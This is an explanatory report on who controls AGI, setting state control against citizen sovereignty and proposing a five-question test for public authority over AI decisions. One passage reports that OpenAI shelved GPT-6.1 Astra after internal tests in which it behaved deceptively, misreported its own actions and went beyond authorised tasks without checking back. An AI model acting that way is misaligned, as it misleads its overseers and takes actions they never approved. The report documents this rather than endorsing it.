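# State control of AGI and citizen sovereignty over AI: what the distinction means and whether citizens can have it

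## What state control and citizen sovereignty mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions differ. *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024) sets the threshold at the median human's performance in every cognitive function. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) requires that a system can quickly learn to perform at a high level wherever humans can. By either definition, whoever directs AGI directs much of what a society can do, and most plans give that role to a government or a company.

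State control of AGI means that a government decides what the system is for, who may use it and when to switch it off. Citizen sovereignty means that citizens hold the final authority over it and can use and enforce that authority, whoever runs it day to day. A government can control AGI on its citizens' behalf, against their wishes, or without their knowing much about it, so state control can exist with or without citizen sovereignty. Control from above is the broader term for power that a government or a company holds over an AI system, whether or not it serves citizens.

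This power gathers easily in a few hands because of how AI models are made and sold. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Training one takes so much compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run models, that few companies or states can pay for it. The result is a file of weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever has a copy and enough compute can run it. The owner can copy the file at almost no cost, keep it on guarded servers and sell access as a service. Customers then send questions and receive answers without ever possessing the model, and the owner can change its behaviour or cut them off. Russell thinks general-purpose AI could in principle put an entire organisation of software agents and robots at everyone's disposal, but he warns that corporations, elites or countries may try to hoard it. He values the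 prize, the extra income from raising the whole world to a respectable rich-country standard of living, at $13.5 quadrillion in present terms.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The paper separates the entity that sets the goals from the system it uses to reach them, and stresses that control is always relative to somebody. Describing an AGI as "under control" is therefore incomplete without saying who controls it. A defence ministry may control a model while the citizens who pay for it can neither set its goals nor change them.

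### Three things called sovereignty

Sovereignty is final authority, and the oldest democratic use of the word gives that authority to the people jointly. Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), treats the legislature as the supreme power in a functioning state but says it holds that power on trust. If legislators betray the trust, the people retain "a supreme power to remove or alter the legislative". Rousseau went further in *The Social Contract* (1762), locating sovereignty in the general will of the citizens and denying that anybody could represent it. Modern constitutions range between these positions. Citizens may vote on laws themselves, elect and recall representatives, or keep a veto. Collective sovereignty applies this idea to AI. It also inherits a problem raised by the British jurist Ivor Jennings, that the people cannot decide until somebody decides who the people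 are. The problem arises for AI because people in Lagos and Jakarta use a model trained in California but have no vote there.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill applies the word to the individual: "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." He argues that society may use compulsion to prevent harm to others, but that a person's independence is absolute in what concerns only himself. Individual sovereignty over AI is this kind of authority over the AI a person uses and the AI that others use on her. It includes, for example, choosing which assistant to consult and being able to refuse a decision a machine makes about her. Citizen sovereignty covers both the joint and the personal form.

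Governments usually use "sovereign AI" to mean a country's independence from foreign suppliers of chips, models and cloud services. A state that trains its own model in its own data centres and uses it to watch the population has a great deal of this independence, but its citizens have no sovereignty over the model. The independence still matters to citizens, because a parliament will struggle to enforce its decisions about a model that a foreign company can alter or withdraw.

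### Whose preferences a deferential machine would follow

Russell also made an influential proposal for keeping capable machines under human direction. AI designers ordinarily give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. He expects this to go badly because nobody can write down a complete and correct objective for the real world, and a capable machine will defend a wrong one against interference. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he offers three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour.

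The machine defers because it is uncertain about what the person wants. Suppose a household robot is considering an action that it thinks has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of +2. If the robot announces its plan and leaves the off switch within reach, an owner who knows what she wants will stop it in the bad case. The expected value then rises to +6 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0), so the robot does better by letting her decide. Russell and three co-authors proved a general version of this result in 2017. Under their assumptions, a machine that is uncertain about a person's preferences never loses by allowing her to switch it off.

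Suppose the owner's brother also lives in the house, and the action is worth +10 to her and −10 to him. If the robot knows both figures exactly, it has nothing left to learn, so deference gives it no guidance. It must either weigh the siblings' interests against each other or obey whoever is holding the switch. Russell concedes this point. His list of open research problems includes how to serve several people with different interests, what to do about the preferences of evil people, and how to compare the strength of different people's wishes.

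Russell's principles also do not require a machine to ask people what they want, since it can infer their preferences from behaviour. It could look after a population well even if those people had no means of instructing or overruling it, and so were not sovereign. Preferences also change, and Russell worries that a machine might gradually mould them into ones that are easier to satisfy. He compares this with the way propaganda makes people comply with existing power structures. A government that shaped what its citizens wanted, and then used an AI system to supply it, could comply with the letter of his first principle.

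The standard formula for an AI that serves several people is that it should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) states this formula but argues for something better. Even those who accept the formula need a rule for combining people's preferences, and AI companies already apply one in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to score answers so that the scores predict the annotators' choices, and further training pushes the main model towards high-scoring answers. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers had recruited annotators through labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. The preferences used in those projects were therefore, in the first instance,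 those of the people who took the job.

When annotators disagree, the scoring model still has to rank the answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, under idealised conditions, standard training ranks them by the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's score is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The rule favours answers that few people strongly object to over answers that a narrow majority likes best. Many developers first replace each split comparison with the majority's verdict, treating the disagreement as noise. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins.

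The choice of rule can settle the outcome by itself. Conitzer and colleagues give this set of 23 ballots over three options:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, elects C with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The ranked pairs method elects B. Copeland's rule produces a three-way tie, because each option wins one head-to-head contest and loses one. All four rules give every voter an equal say, but they give different results, so a company that chooses the rule has a power that its annotators lack. It may not notice that it has made a choice.

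### Inputs and control

The phrase that sets control against sovereignty comes from *Beyond AGI Control*, a short forum post for BeTrueCore, a small project that wants to build an anonymous voting system. The post discusses Russell alongside Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that the state would end up taking charge of AGI. It challenges Russell on whose preferences count and how people authentically express them. It describes Aschenbrenner's state project as "control over AGI — but not sovereignty for citizens". The post promotes infrastructure that, by its own account, nobody has built yet, and it gives no reason why a state's control should exclude that state's citizens.

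Lazar and Pascal come closer to giving one, though they are criticizing companies. Some AI developers collect what they call democratic inputs by asking members of the public how a model should behave. Lazar and Pascal welcome the practice and credit it with noteworthy improvements, but they deny that it amounts to democratic control, because whoever accepts the inputs has already set the agenda and decided where to allow them.

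A company could draw a thousand citizens by lot, ask them to write rules for how its model discusses abortion, and adopt every rule. Those citizens would have real influence, but they would not have decided whether the company may train on medical records, sell to the police or start its next training run, because nobody asked them. The company could also dissolve the panel the next year. Lazar and Pascal expect companies to leave out the questions on which the public interest and the return on investment conflict, such as how to source training data. They argue that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, that investment determines its agenda whatever its corporate structure. They cite OpenAI, where the board of the controlling non-profit dismissed the chief executive in November 2023 and had to take him back within days. The largest question left out is whether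 to build AGI at all. Public debate about guardrails presupposes that the answer is yes, and Lazar and Pascal want citizens to give or refuse permission openly, as societies did when they declined to pursue human cloning.

Somebody always frames the questions, and citizens are sovereign only if they can replace that person or force a question onto the agenda. In parliaments, leaders control the timetable and most citizens never place an item on it. If that alone cancelled citizens' control, hardly any democracy would have control of anything. But voters can throw out leaders who refuse to debate a subject, or found a party that will, whereas members of a company's panel can only decline the next invitation. Older scales of public participation rank consultation well below citizen control for much the same reason.

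### Whether an elected government's control is already the people's

One serious reply in defense of state control is that citizens of a democracy can replace their government. They do not directly command the army or set interest rates, yet few people conclude that a democracy's army is outside popular control. This fits Locke's picture, in which the government acts and the people keep the power to remove it. A government can also guard secrets, employ experts, decide within hours and legally force a company to obey, all of which a citizens' panel would struggle to do. Lazar and Pascal themselves allow that the people may govern through representatives. On this view, a national AGI project under an elected president and a watchful legislature would give citizens as much sovereignty over AGI as they have over anything else, and the contrast between state control and citizen sovereignty applies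 only to dictatorships.

McGarry (2026), in *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, denies that control by officeholders amounts to control by the people. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, a supply-chain risk to national security. Anthropic had objected to the use of its AI for domestic surveillance and wholly autonomous weapons, and wanted to keep the technical ability to restrain the government's use of it. McGarry writes that the American people did not try to subdue Anthropic; officials of the Trump administration did, for their own reasons and incentives. He was writing for the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a group that campaigns for limited government, and his remedy is to leave AI companies free, which would leave the decision with other people whom no citizen elected. His example is also weak evidence,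 because elected governments routinely make decisions without a specific mandate. He would need to show that voters disliked the decision and could not reverse it, and the Anthropic dispute does not establish that.

The disagreement is therefore partly about facts. Political scientists can compare what majorities want with what governments later do. For AI, the informative cases would be those in which the public disagrees with ministers or with the companies that supply them. If policy tends to follow the public in those cases, the defender of elected control is largely right. A change of government would be a sharper test. If a party wins on a promise to stop some official use of an AI system, researchers can check whether the use stops or continues under another name. Secrecy makes both kinds of evidence hard to collect in defence and intelligence, where a state would probably use its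 strongest models, and voters cannot punish a use they never hear about. Past evidence also cannot settle whether voters could still remove a government that had AGI.

Elected ministers can also lose control of the AGI they are supposed to direct. Lazar and Pascal expect that if AGI governs better than people do, officials will be tempted to let it carry out policies, then choose among them, and eventually set priorities. They cite decades of automation research that, in their reading, shows that people assigned to step in at critical moments regularly fail to use the controls they have. A minister who approves whatever the system recommends still has formal control, but under the definition Chin and colleagues propose, she is no longer in control because she has stopped setting the goals. Her voters have then lost control too, even if the election was fair.

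### When a majority overrules a person

Even if every link holds and the government does exactly what most citizens want, liberals still have an objection. McGarry argues that "democratic control" of AI means conformity, whereas free societies keep a large area in which people decide for themselves and decide differently. He notes that 50.1 per cent of a population may agree on something for a while, but that this is rarely "the will of the people" in any grander sense. He shares Tocqueville's fear of a mild, detailed despotism whose subjects can tell themselves that they obey only themselves.

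Suppose several hundred thousand people in a country run a capable model on their own computers, from weights that a company has published. They use it for letters, tax questions and medical worries that they would rather not share with anyone. The country then holds a fair and binding referendum, and 55 per cent vote to ban private use of the model. Collective sovereignty has worked as intended, but a woman who used the model only for her own affairs must now delete it and has lost her authority over it.

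On Mill's principle, whether she has a just complaint depends on the reason for the ban. If the majority finds it degrading to confide in a machine, Mill would let them argue and plead with her, but not compel her. If the model can guide someone through making a pathogen, running it may harm others, and compulsion becomes permissible. In the likely case, which is also the hard one, nearly all users are harmless and the state cannot tell in advance which are not. Mill's principle does not specify how probable and how severe a harm must be to justify restraining everybody, so two people could agree on every fact about the model and still vote differently.

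Individual freedom can also defeat collective authority. One person who publishes the weights of a dangerous model decides for everyone, since no later vote can recall the copies. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) describe a similar pair of dangers for whole societies, using the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. AGI could push a society out of the corridor, either into a "despotic Leviathan" that watches and controls everyone or into an "absent Leviathan" that loses its legitimacy to private actors with their own AGI.

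Anyone designing a body for citizens to decide jointly about AI therefore has to say which decisions a majority may take and which stay with each person. Constitutions usually handle this with rights that an ordinary majority cannot repeal. Such a right would protect the woman with the harmless letters only if its drafters had considered private computing worth protecting and had found a way to treat her differently from the neighbour who wants the pathogen.

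## How to tell whether citizens are sovereign over an AI system

An elected government and a company that consults a panel of citizens can both claim that the public is in charge of their AI. To check the claim, people need questions specific enough that a supporter and a critic would give the same answers. The five questions below are a new synthesis of half a century of writing about participation and democracy, much of it older than modern AI. The writers they draw on might reject parts of the result.

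### Ladders and levels

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* in 1969. Federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods then required officials to involve residents, and officials often did so without giving up any power. Her ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to educate or "cure" residents. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism. Residents learn of the plans and may comment or even sit on a committee, but officials decide whether to act on what they say. Residents begin to gain power at partnership, where they negotiate and share decisions with officials. With delegated power, residents hold a majority or a veto, and with citizen control they run the programme themselves.

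*Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) argues that people affected by AI should be entitled to help govern it, and adapts her ladder into four tiers. In the consumer-based tier, people use AI services and perhaps fill in a survey. In the tier led by private organisations, companies take some feedback but still own the plans. In the government-controlled tier, agencies set binding standards and hold consultations. In the citizen-controlled tier, communities own training data through trusts or cooperatives, and citizens' assemblies oversee deployment and audits. The paper also looks at nine participatory AI projects and finds that many shared knowledge more than power.

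The order of these tiers is open to doubt. A company that gave its users an enforceable veto over training data would be on the second tier, while a secret police force that ran its own model would be on the third, which is higher. The tiers combine who holds the system with how much power citizens have over the holder, but one doesn't determine the other. Mushkani and colleagues partly concede this when they warn that governments may overlook local knowledge and follow their own agendas.

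*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Democracy Levels framework. The framework starts with a body that could decide alone, such as a company or a regulator, and grades how much of the decision that body has handed to a democratic process. The idea comes from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes in stages from the driver to the machine. The paper's running example is a set of rules on how an AI system may try to persuade people.

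| Level | What the democratic process does | Rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules |
| L1 | Informs the decision | Citizens make recommendations, and the company interprets them as it likes |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | Citizens write finished rules, which apply unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Binds the company | The company must apply the citizens' rules unless a procedure fixed beforehand finds them infeasible |
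| L4 | Starts automatically | A condition fixed beforehand, such as the coming deployment of a new model, triggers a binding process |
| L5 | Governs itself | Citizens' bodies that check one another also decide when and how such processes start |

An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions, such as L2 for releasing models and L4 for the rules those models follow. In 2023 Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for a model. Its researchers removed duplicates, reworded some principles and trained a research model on the result. Anthropic later used one clause to train a model that the public used. Ovadya and colleagues place this process at L1, but think it could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the group's principles.

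A high level in Ovadya and colleagues' framework does not make a body democratic. Meta's Oversight Board works at L4 when it rules on individual posts, since Meta has to comply, but the board was not designed to represent Meta's users. Ovadya and colleagues therefore grade the process separately, on its quality (such as whether participants are representative and informed), whether the company can bind itself, and whether the public knows of the process and accepts it. But the framework assumes that whoever holds power has decided to hand it over, so it is less useful to citizens when the holder has not.

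### Conditions from democratic theory

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the American political scientist Robert Dahl listed five criteria for a group of people to govern themselves as equals. Members need adequate chances to express their views and raise questions, equal votes in the final decision, and the opportunity to learn what would serve their interests. Nearly all adults must be members. The members must also have final control of the agenda, meaning that they alone choose which matters they will decide.

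An arrangement can meet the other four criteria and still fail the criterion of agenda control. For example, if a town's residents vote fairly, equally and with good information on the colour of the buses, but the bus company sets the fares and routes, the residents do not govern their buses. Dahl let members delegate, so citizens can leave the design of a training run to engineers, or the approval of models to a regulator, and still control the agenda as long as they can take those decisions back.

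Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, bases his account of popular control on a theory of freedom. He holds that a person is unfree when someone else could interfere with her at will, even if they never do. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. A state interferes with everybody, so in *On the People's Terms* (2012) he asks when its power does not make its citizens unfree. He answers that they must share control of the state, and that this control must be individualised, unconditioned and efficacious. Individualised control gives each citizen an equal share. Unconditioned control does not depend on the government, or anyone else, being willing to go along with it. Efficacious control shapes what the state does so thoroughly that a citizen on the losing side can put her loss down to bad luck rather than a hostile will.

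### The five questions

1. Agenda: can citizens put the decision on the agenda?
2. Equal say: does each citizen have an equal say in it?
3. Effect: does their decision change what the holder does?
4. Goodwill: does their power survive a holder who dislikes the result?
5. Durability: would it survive if nobody needed their work and taxes any longer?

The holder is whoever in fact controls the system, whether a government, a company or another body.

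The agenda question comes from Dahl, and the top two Democracy Levels address similar issues. A good answer cites a rule, rather than an address for suggestions, and the rule specifies how many citizens, or which of their representatives, can force a question onto the agenda and how soon the holder must deal with it.

Citizens can have an equal say through one vote each, an equal chance of being drawn by lot, or representatives who answer to equal numbers of people. Allocating votes in proportion to shares, subscriptions or digital tokens does not give citizens an equal say, however many people hold them.

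To judge how much effect citizens had, an investigator has to work out what the holder would have done without them. If a panel recommends what the company had already planned, the match doesn't show whether the panel had a large influence or none. Citizens must also be able to see what happened afterwards. Chin and colleagues hold that anyone in control needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and must be able to reset goals as well as set them. An assembly that bans a practice but never learns whether the ban was followed has only the deciding part of that loop.

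The question about goodwill applies Pettit's idea of unconditioned control to AI. The best evidence is a case in which the holder opposed a decision, lost, and had to carry it out anyway. Where no such case exists, an investigator can ask who possesses the weights and the data centre, who funds the citizens' body and can dissolve it, and whether a court would order the holder to comply. A company could promise to treat a panel's rules as binding and keep the promise for years. It would then reach L3 on the Democracy Levels, and the answer to the question about effect would be yes, but the answer on goodwill would still be no if no one could enforce the promise.

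Durability has no exact counterpart in Dahl or Pettit, who wrote about states that needed their people. Rulers have usually had to listen to those who work, pay taxes and serve in armies, and AGI may weaken that leverage. Ovadya and colleagues mention a related worry, that companies built around AI could dominate the economy and leave more and more people without economic or democratic influence. Assessing durability always requires judgement, because it depends on what would still constrain the holder in a hypothetical future where citizens had nothing left to withhold. One such constraint could be control of the hardware by several bodies that do not trust one another.

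If the answer to any of the first four questions is no, citizens lack final authority over that decision, whatever the other answers are. For example, a panel whose members have perfectly equal votes lacks final authority if it has no means of enforcing those votes. If only durability fails, citizens have final authority now but may lose it. Many honest answers will be "partly", in which case it is useful to say which part is missing. The test applies to one decision at a time, because citizens may control how a model treats medical questions but have no power over who buys the model.

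### The questions for one person

The test of individual sovereignty is whether a person can refuse an AI system, leave it and take her data with her, and run a system that nobody else can alter or switch off.

A citizen's right to refuse AI has to cover systems that others use on her, as when an employer screens her job application or an agency assesses her claim for benefits. The right is worth little if refusing means an eight-month wait, so whether citizens are sovereign depends on what happens to people who say no. Leaving an AI system is also harder than cancelling a subscription. Ovadya and colleagues observe that AI systems often do not work with one another, and that switching is hardest when the assistant is built into a device or another product. Someone who has told an assistant about her work and health for three years loses a lot if she cannot take that history with her.

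Few people can now say yes to the third part. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that the company blocked all access to its newest models to be sure of complying, so American customers lost access too. Someone running published weights on her own computer would have been unaffected, though her model would probably have been weaker. Her copy also would not have protected her from the model her bank used, so refusal needs a separate question.

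### Six decisions and who makes them now

"Who controls AI?" is too broad to answer. Six narrower decisions cover most of what citizens might want to control. For the leading American companies, the position in late 2026 is roughly this:

| Decision | Who decides in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whether to train a more capable system | The developer's executives |
| What rules it follows | A small number of the developer's staff, sometimes after asking the public |
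| Who gets access, and when | The developer, with US officials testing and clearing some releases |
| What the state may use it for | Officials, within the law and any limits that suppliers can make them accept |
| Who gets the money | The company's board and investors, after tax |
| Who can stop it | The developer, and the US government when it orders a company to cut off users |

Control over an AI system is easiest to see during training. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI took both steps itself, which shows that it can stop a system before anyone outside the company has used it.

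The rules a model follows result from many smaller choices. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, trace the development of a typical system from the decision whether to build it, through the data, labels and design, to the training objectives. They conclude that a few people now make many of the most important choices. They do not expect the public to have opinions about network architecture itself, but it affects how far anyone can explain a model's answers and how much energy the model uses, and people do have opinions about those.

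In November OpenAI let a few vetted customers use GPT-6 Cyber, which can find flaws in software and show how attackers would exploit them. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla classed as high severity. Few people would want such a tool sold to anyone who asks, so somebody has to choose the customers, and at present a company makes that choice.

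The entry on state use is the least settled. In June, Anthropic was still in a legal and regulatory dispute with the government after its clash with the Defense Department, so courts may yet change the limits. The companies' finances are clearer. Bloomberg puts the valuation in OpenAI's latest funding round at $1.25 trillion, and it reported in mid-November that Anthropic was days away from a stock-market debut. A listing lets members of the public buy shares, but shareholders ordinarily vote in proportion to what they own, so it does not give citizens an equal say.

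### Releasing a frontier model: GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back two models in 2026, one because the government asked and one by its own choice.

In early June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme under which developers may offer their most powerful models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of organisations. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it restricted access at the government's request, but objected that doing so "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". The Stack cites a count of 20 partners with access through Amazon's cloud service.

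Accounts differ on who picked these partners. OpenAI wrote that it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent a list. The day before, chief executive Sam Altman had reportedly told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". IBTimes UK's *GPT-5.6 Rollout Delayed*, which quotes the memo, adds that nobody had published the approval criteria. Altman also said publicly that he did not mind extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

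The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The administration gave permission, and the public launch followed on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began.

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor in internal tests. In some of them it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

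Officials raised the first decision, OpenAI raised the second after its own tests, and citizens raised neither. Americans who wanted GPT-5.6 sooner, or wanted officials to examine it for longer, could write to a member of Congress, but neither the order nor the request gave them a way to make anyone consider the question.

The best argument that citizens had an equal say in the GPT-5.6 delay is that Americans had elected the president whose administration asked for it. But they voted long before the model existed, and on many other issues too. When the question of a delay arose, a few officials and one company discussed it among themselves. People outside the United States waited the same thirteen days but had no vote. The public had no say in the Astra decision.

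The GPT-5.6 delay kept most people from using the model until July, but the administration made the decision that caused it. That decision counts as the citizens' own only if the government was acting as their agent and they could have corrected it, which is difficult when the criteria are unpublished. Citizens made no decision about Astra that could have had an effect.

The two cases differ most in how much they depended on the company's goodwill. OpenAI disliked the restriction but complied, so the government's power has held at least once against a reluctant company. This is a real advantage of state control, and no citizens' panel run by an AI company has shown anything like it. The extent of that power is unclear. The scheme was voluntary, and OpenAI said it complied because this looked like the quickest route to a general release, but it had just watched the government restrict Anthropic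 and could reasonably have doubted that it could refuse without consequences. Citizens gained no such power, and the scheme gave them no remedy if they wanted something that officials did not. With Astra, the company that held the model also made the decision, and it could have changed its mind and released the model the following week.

Neither episode made citizens' power over AI more durable. Citizens had no power over the second decision, and their power over the first came entirely from elections, so it will last as long as elections continue to bind the government.

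Both decisions may nevertheless have been good for the public. A model that misstates what it has done is a poor product to release to millions of people, and a security check is worth a two-week delay. But Jain also said that anything to do with safety involves a trade-off, which means somebody has to choose how much usefulness to give up for how much safety. If its account of the tests is right, OpenAI chose well here, in the way that Pettit's kind master treats the slave well. Conversely, citizens with a binding vote could have made the mistake of insisting on the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

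An ordinary law on model releases could satisfy the first four questions. It could require a public decision whenever a developer proposed to release a model above a stated level of capability, and name who decides and how citizens choose or replace them. It could also require the criteria and test results to be published as far as security allowed, and let a court block unapproved releases. The question of durability would remain open, because a court order depends on the government's willingness to enforce it.

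### Where the test is weak

None of the five questions tests how competently citizens rule. A body could pass all five and still approve a model that helps someone make a pathogen, because its members had misread the evidence. Dahl did include understanding among his criteria, and Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving a badly informed process to a higher level only binds everyone to a poor decision. Competence is left out on purpose, because a holder who could disqualify citizens for ignorance would always have a reason to do so. Designers therefore have to deal with it separately. Mushkani and colleagues suggest that in fields such as medicine and aviation, communities should set the values and objectives while specialists handle the technical parameters. This helps, but the two roles are hard to separate when the main dispute is over how dangerous a model is, which is both a technical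 question and the whole of what the citizens have to decide.

The test also does not determine which people should count as "citizens." The order to Anthropic in June concerned foreign nationals, who could not vote for the government that issued it. A fully democratic American procedure would score five out of five for Americans but zero for those foreign nationals. An investigator can only state whose sovereignty is being tested, then repeat the questions for everyone else the decision affects.

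Much of ordinary democratic government, including defence policy, would fail these questions if they were applied strictly, so knowing only that a new AI institution fails them is not very informative. It is more useful to ask whether citizens would have more power over the release of models than they now have over the licensing of medicines, and which of the five answers explains the difference.

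Secrecy can make these questions impossible to answer. The public knows why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only because OpenAI chose to explain, and it does not know what the government looked for in the users of GPT-5.6. When a holder will not release the facts, it is safer to record the answer as "unknown" and treat it as a no until the holder produces evidence, because citizens cannot correct a decision they cannot examine.

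## Putting the state in charge, or leaving companies in charge

Whoever holds an AI system can act before others object, so anyone designing control over AGI has to decide early who should hold it. A handful of companies hold the most capable American models in late 2026, and the obvious alternative holder is the government.

### Aschenbrenner's case for the state

The best-known case for government control is *The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that start-ups cannot remain in control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at intellectual work.

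He begins with military power. He expects superintelligence to produce new kinds of weapons and to make the entire American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s. A lead of a few months could then decide a war. On this view, anyone building such a system is running a defence project, even if the company is nominally private.

Foreign spies would make a project to build superintelligence their main target, and a spy who copied the model's weights would have the superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably can't keep out a determined state. Keeping one out would take extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, sealed workplaces and physically guarded data centres, and he believes only a government can provide all of that. He thinks the need for this security is almost enough on its own to justify a government project.

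Somebody must also command the system. Aschenbrenner objects to putting a chief executive in command, who might gain enough power to overthrow the government, or a non-profit board. Democracies have already decided that elected governments control the armed forces. He writes that the American military could seize power tomorrow if it wanted to, but that centuries-old checks restrain it, including the constitution, courts, laws and norms such as generals' refusal to follow illegal orders. He contrasts these with AI companies' special governance structures, which he says collapsed at their first test, presumably referring to the OpenAI board's failure to remove its chief executive.

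He expects regulation, which might seem a milder answer, to be too slow. He imagines a year in which AI systems improve their successors so fast that the situation changes every week. The project might have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months to be surer of its safety, even as intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights. He is confident that companies in a commercial race would decide such questions worse than a government would, but not that a government would decide them well.

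The step about command in Aschenbrenner's argument matters most to citizens, and it is weaker than it looks. The institutions he trusts worked when a government needed thousands of people to carry out an order, any of whom could refuse. A government with an army of AI systems might not need those people. Unlike a bomb, a model can use the same weights to plan a military operation and do a shopkeeper's accounts, so a government that controls its military use also controls its civilian use. Aschenbrenner replies that private civilian uses will flourish once the danger has passed, as Boeing's bombers led to the 707 airliner. But he doesn't say who would decide that it had passed, and whoever did would have a strong reason to wait.

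Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive. He predicts that officials will take charge once they understand what the companies are building, but he leaves open whether they will do it well. He wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm key officials. He thinks the government's relationship with the companies might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or that the AI companies, cloud providers and government might form a joint venture that the companies joined more or less voluntarily. He does not expect soldiers to occupy laboratories. Under contracts like the Pentagon's, a company might still possess the model weights while the state decided what they were used for. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) discusses the chain of command and the ownership of such a project in separate chapters, and anybody drafting a law would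 need to separate them too.

### What had happened by December 2026

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and the project to begin some time between late 2026 and 2028. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the essay's forecasts with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the technical and infrastructure forecasts he examined had come true or were on course, unlike most of the political ones. The AI companies had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions of dollars, no coalition of democracies had formed, and the government had loosened export controls.

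By December officials were much more involved. They had delayed GPT-5.6 and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and the president had put his intelligence chief in charge of AI policy. But the companies still owned their models, trained them and sold access. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so he could still be right, but these events fit better with the "soft nationalisation" that Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis forecast in August 2024. In soft nationalisation, a government uses contracts, orders, vetoes or partial stakes to get much of the control that ownership would bring.

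### How a government can take control

American officials have at least seven routes, which run roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Route | What the state gains | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement terms | The uses that a supplier's contract permits | In use |
| Testing before release | An early look at a model, and influence over its launch | In use, under a voluntary scheme |
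| Supply-chain designation | Power to expel a supplier from defence work | In use against Anthropic |
| Defense Production Act | Orders that a company must accept and put first | Threatened against Anthropic |
| Equity stakes | Shareholder votes, or a veto | Proposed for AI companies, tried in other industries |
| Merger into one project | A single chain of command | No public sign |
| Confiscation | The weights and data centres themselves | No public sign |

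A designation gives the state no control over the supplier it expels, but the threat of one may persuade other suppliers to accept the state's terms. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War, is more direct because it lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before others. An order for more computing time would fit the act easily. An order to retrain a model to remove its restrictions would be harder to defend, because the government would be demanding a product the company had never sold.

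The control a government gets from a stake in a company depends more on the stake's terms than on its size. In 2025 the US government took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel and agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. The same year it approved a Japanese takeover of US Steel in exchange for a single "golden share". That share gives the government far more power over the business than its Intel stake does, because it lets the president veto decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters.

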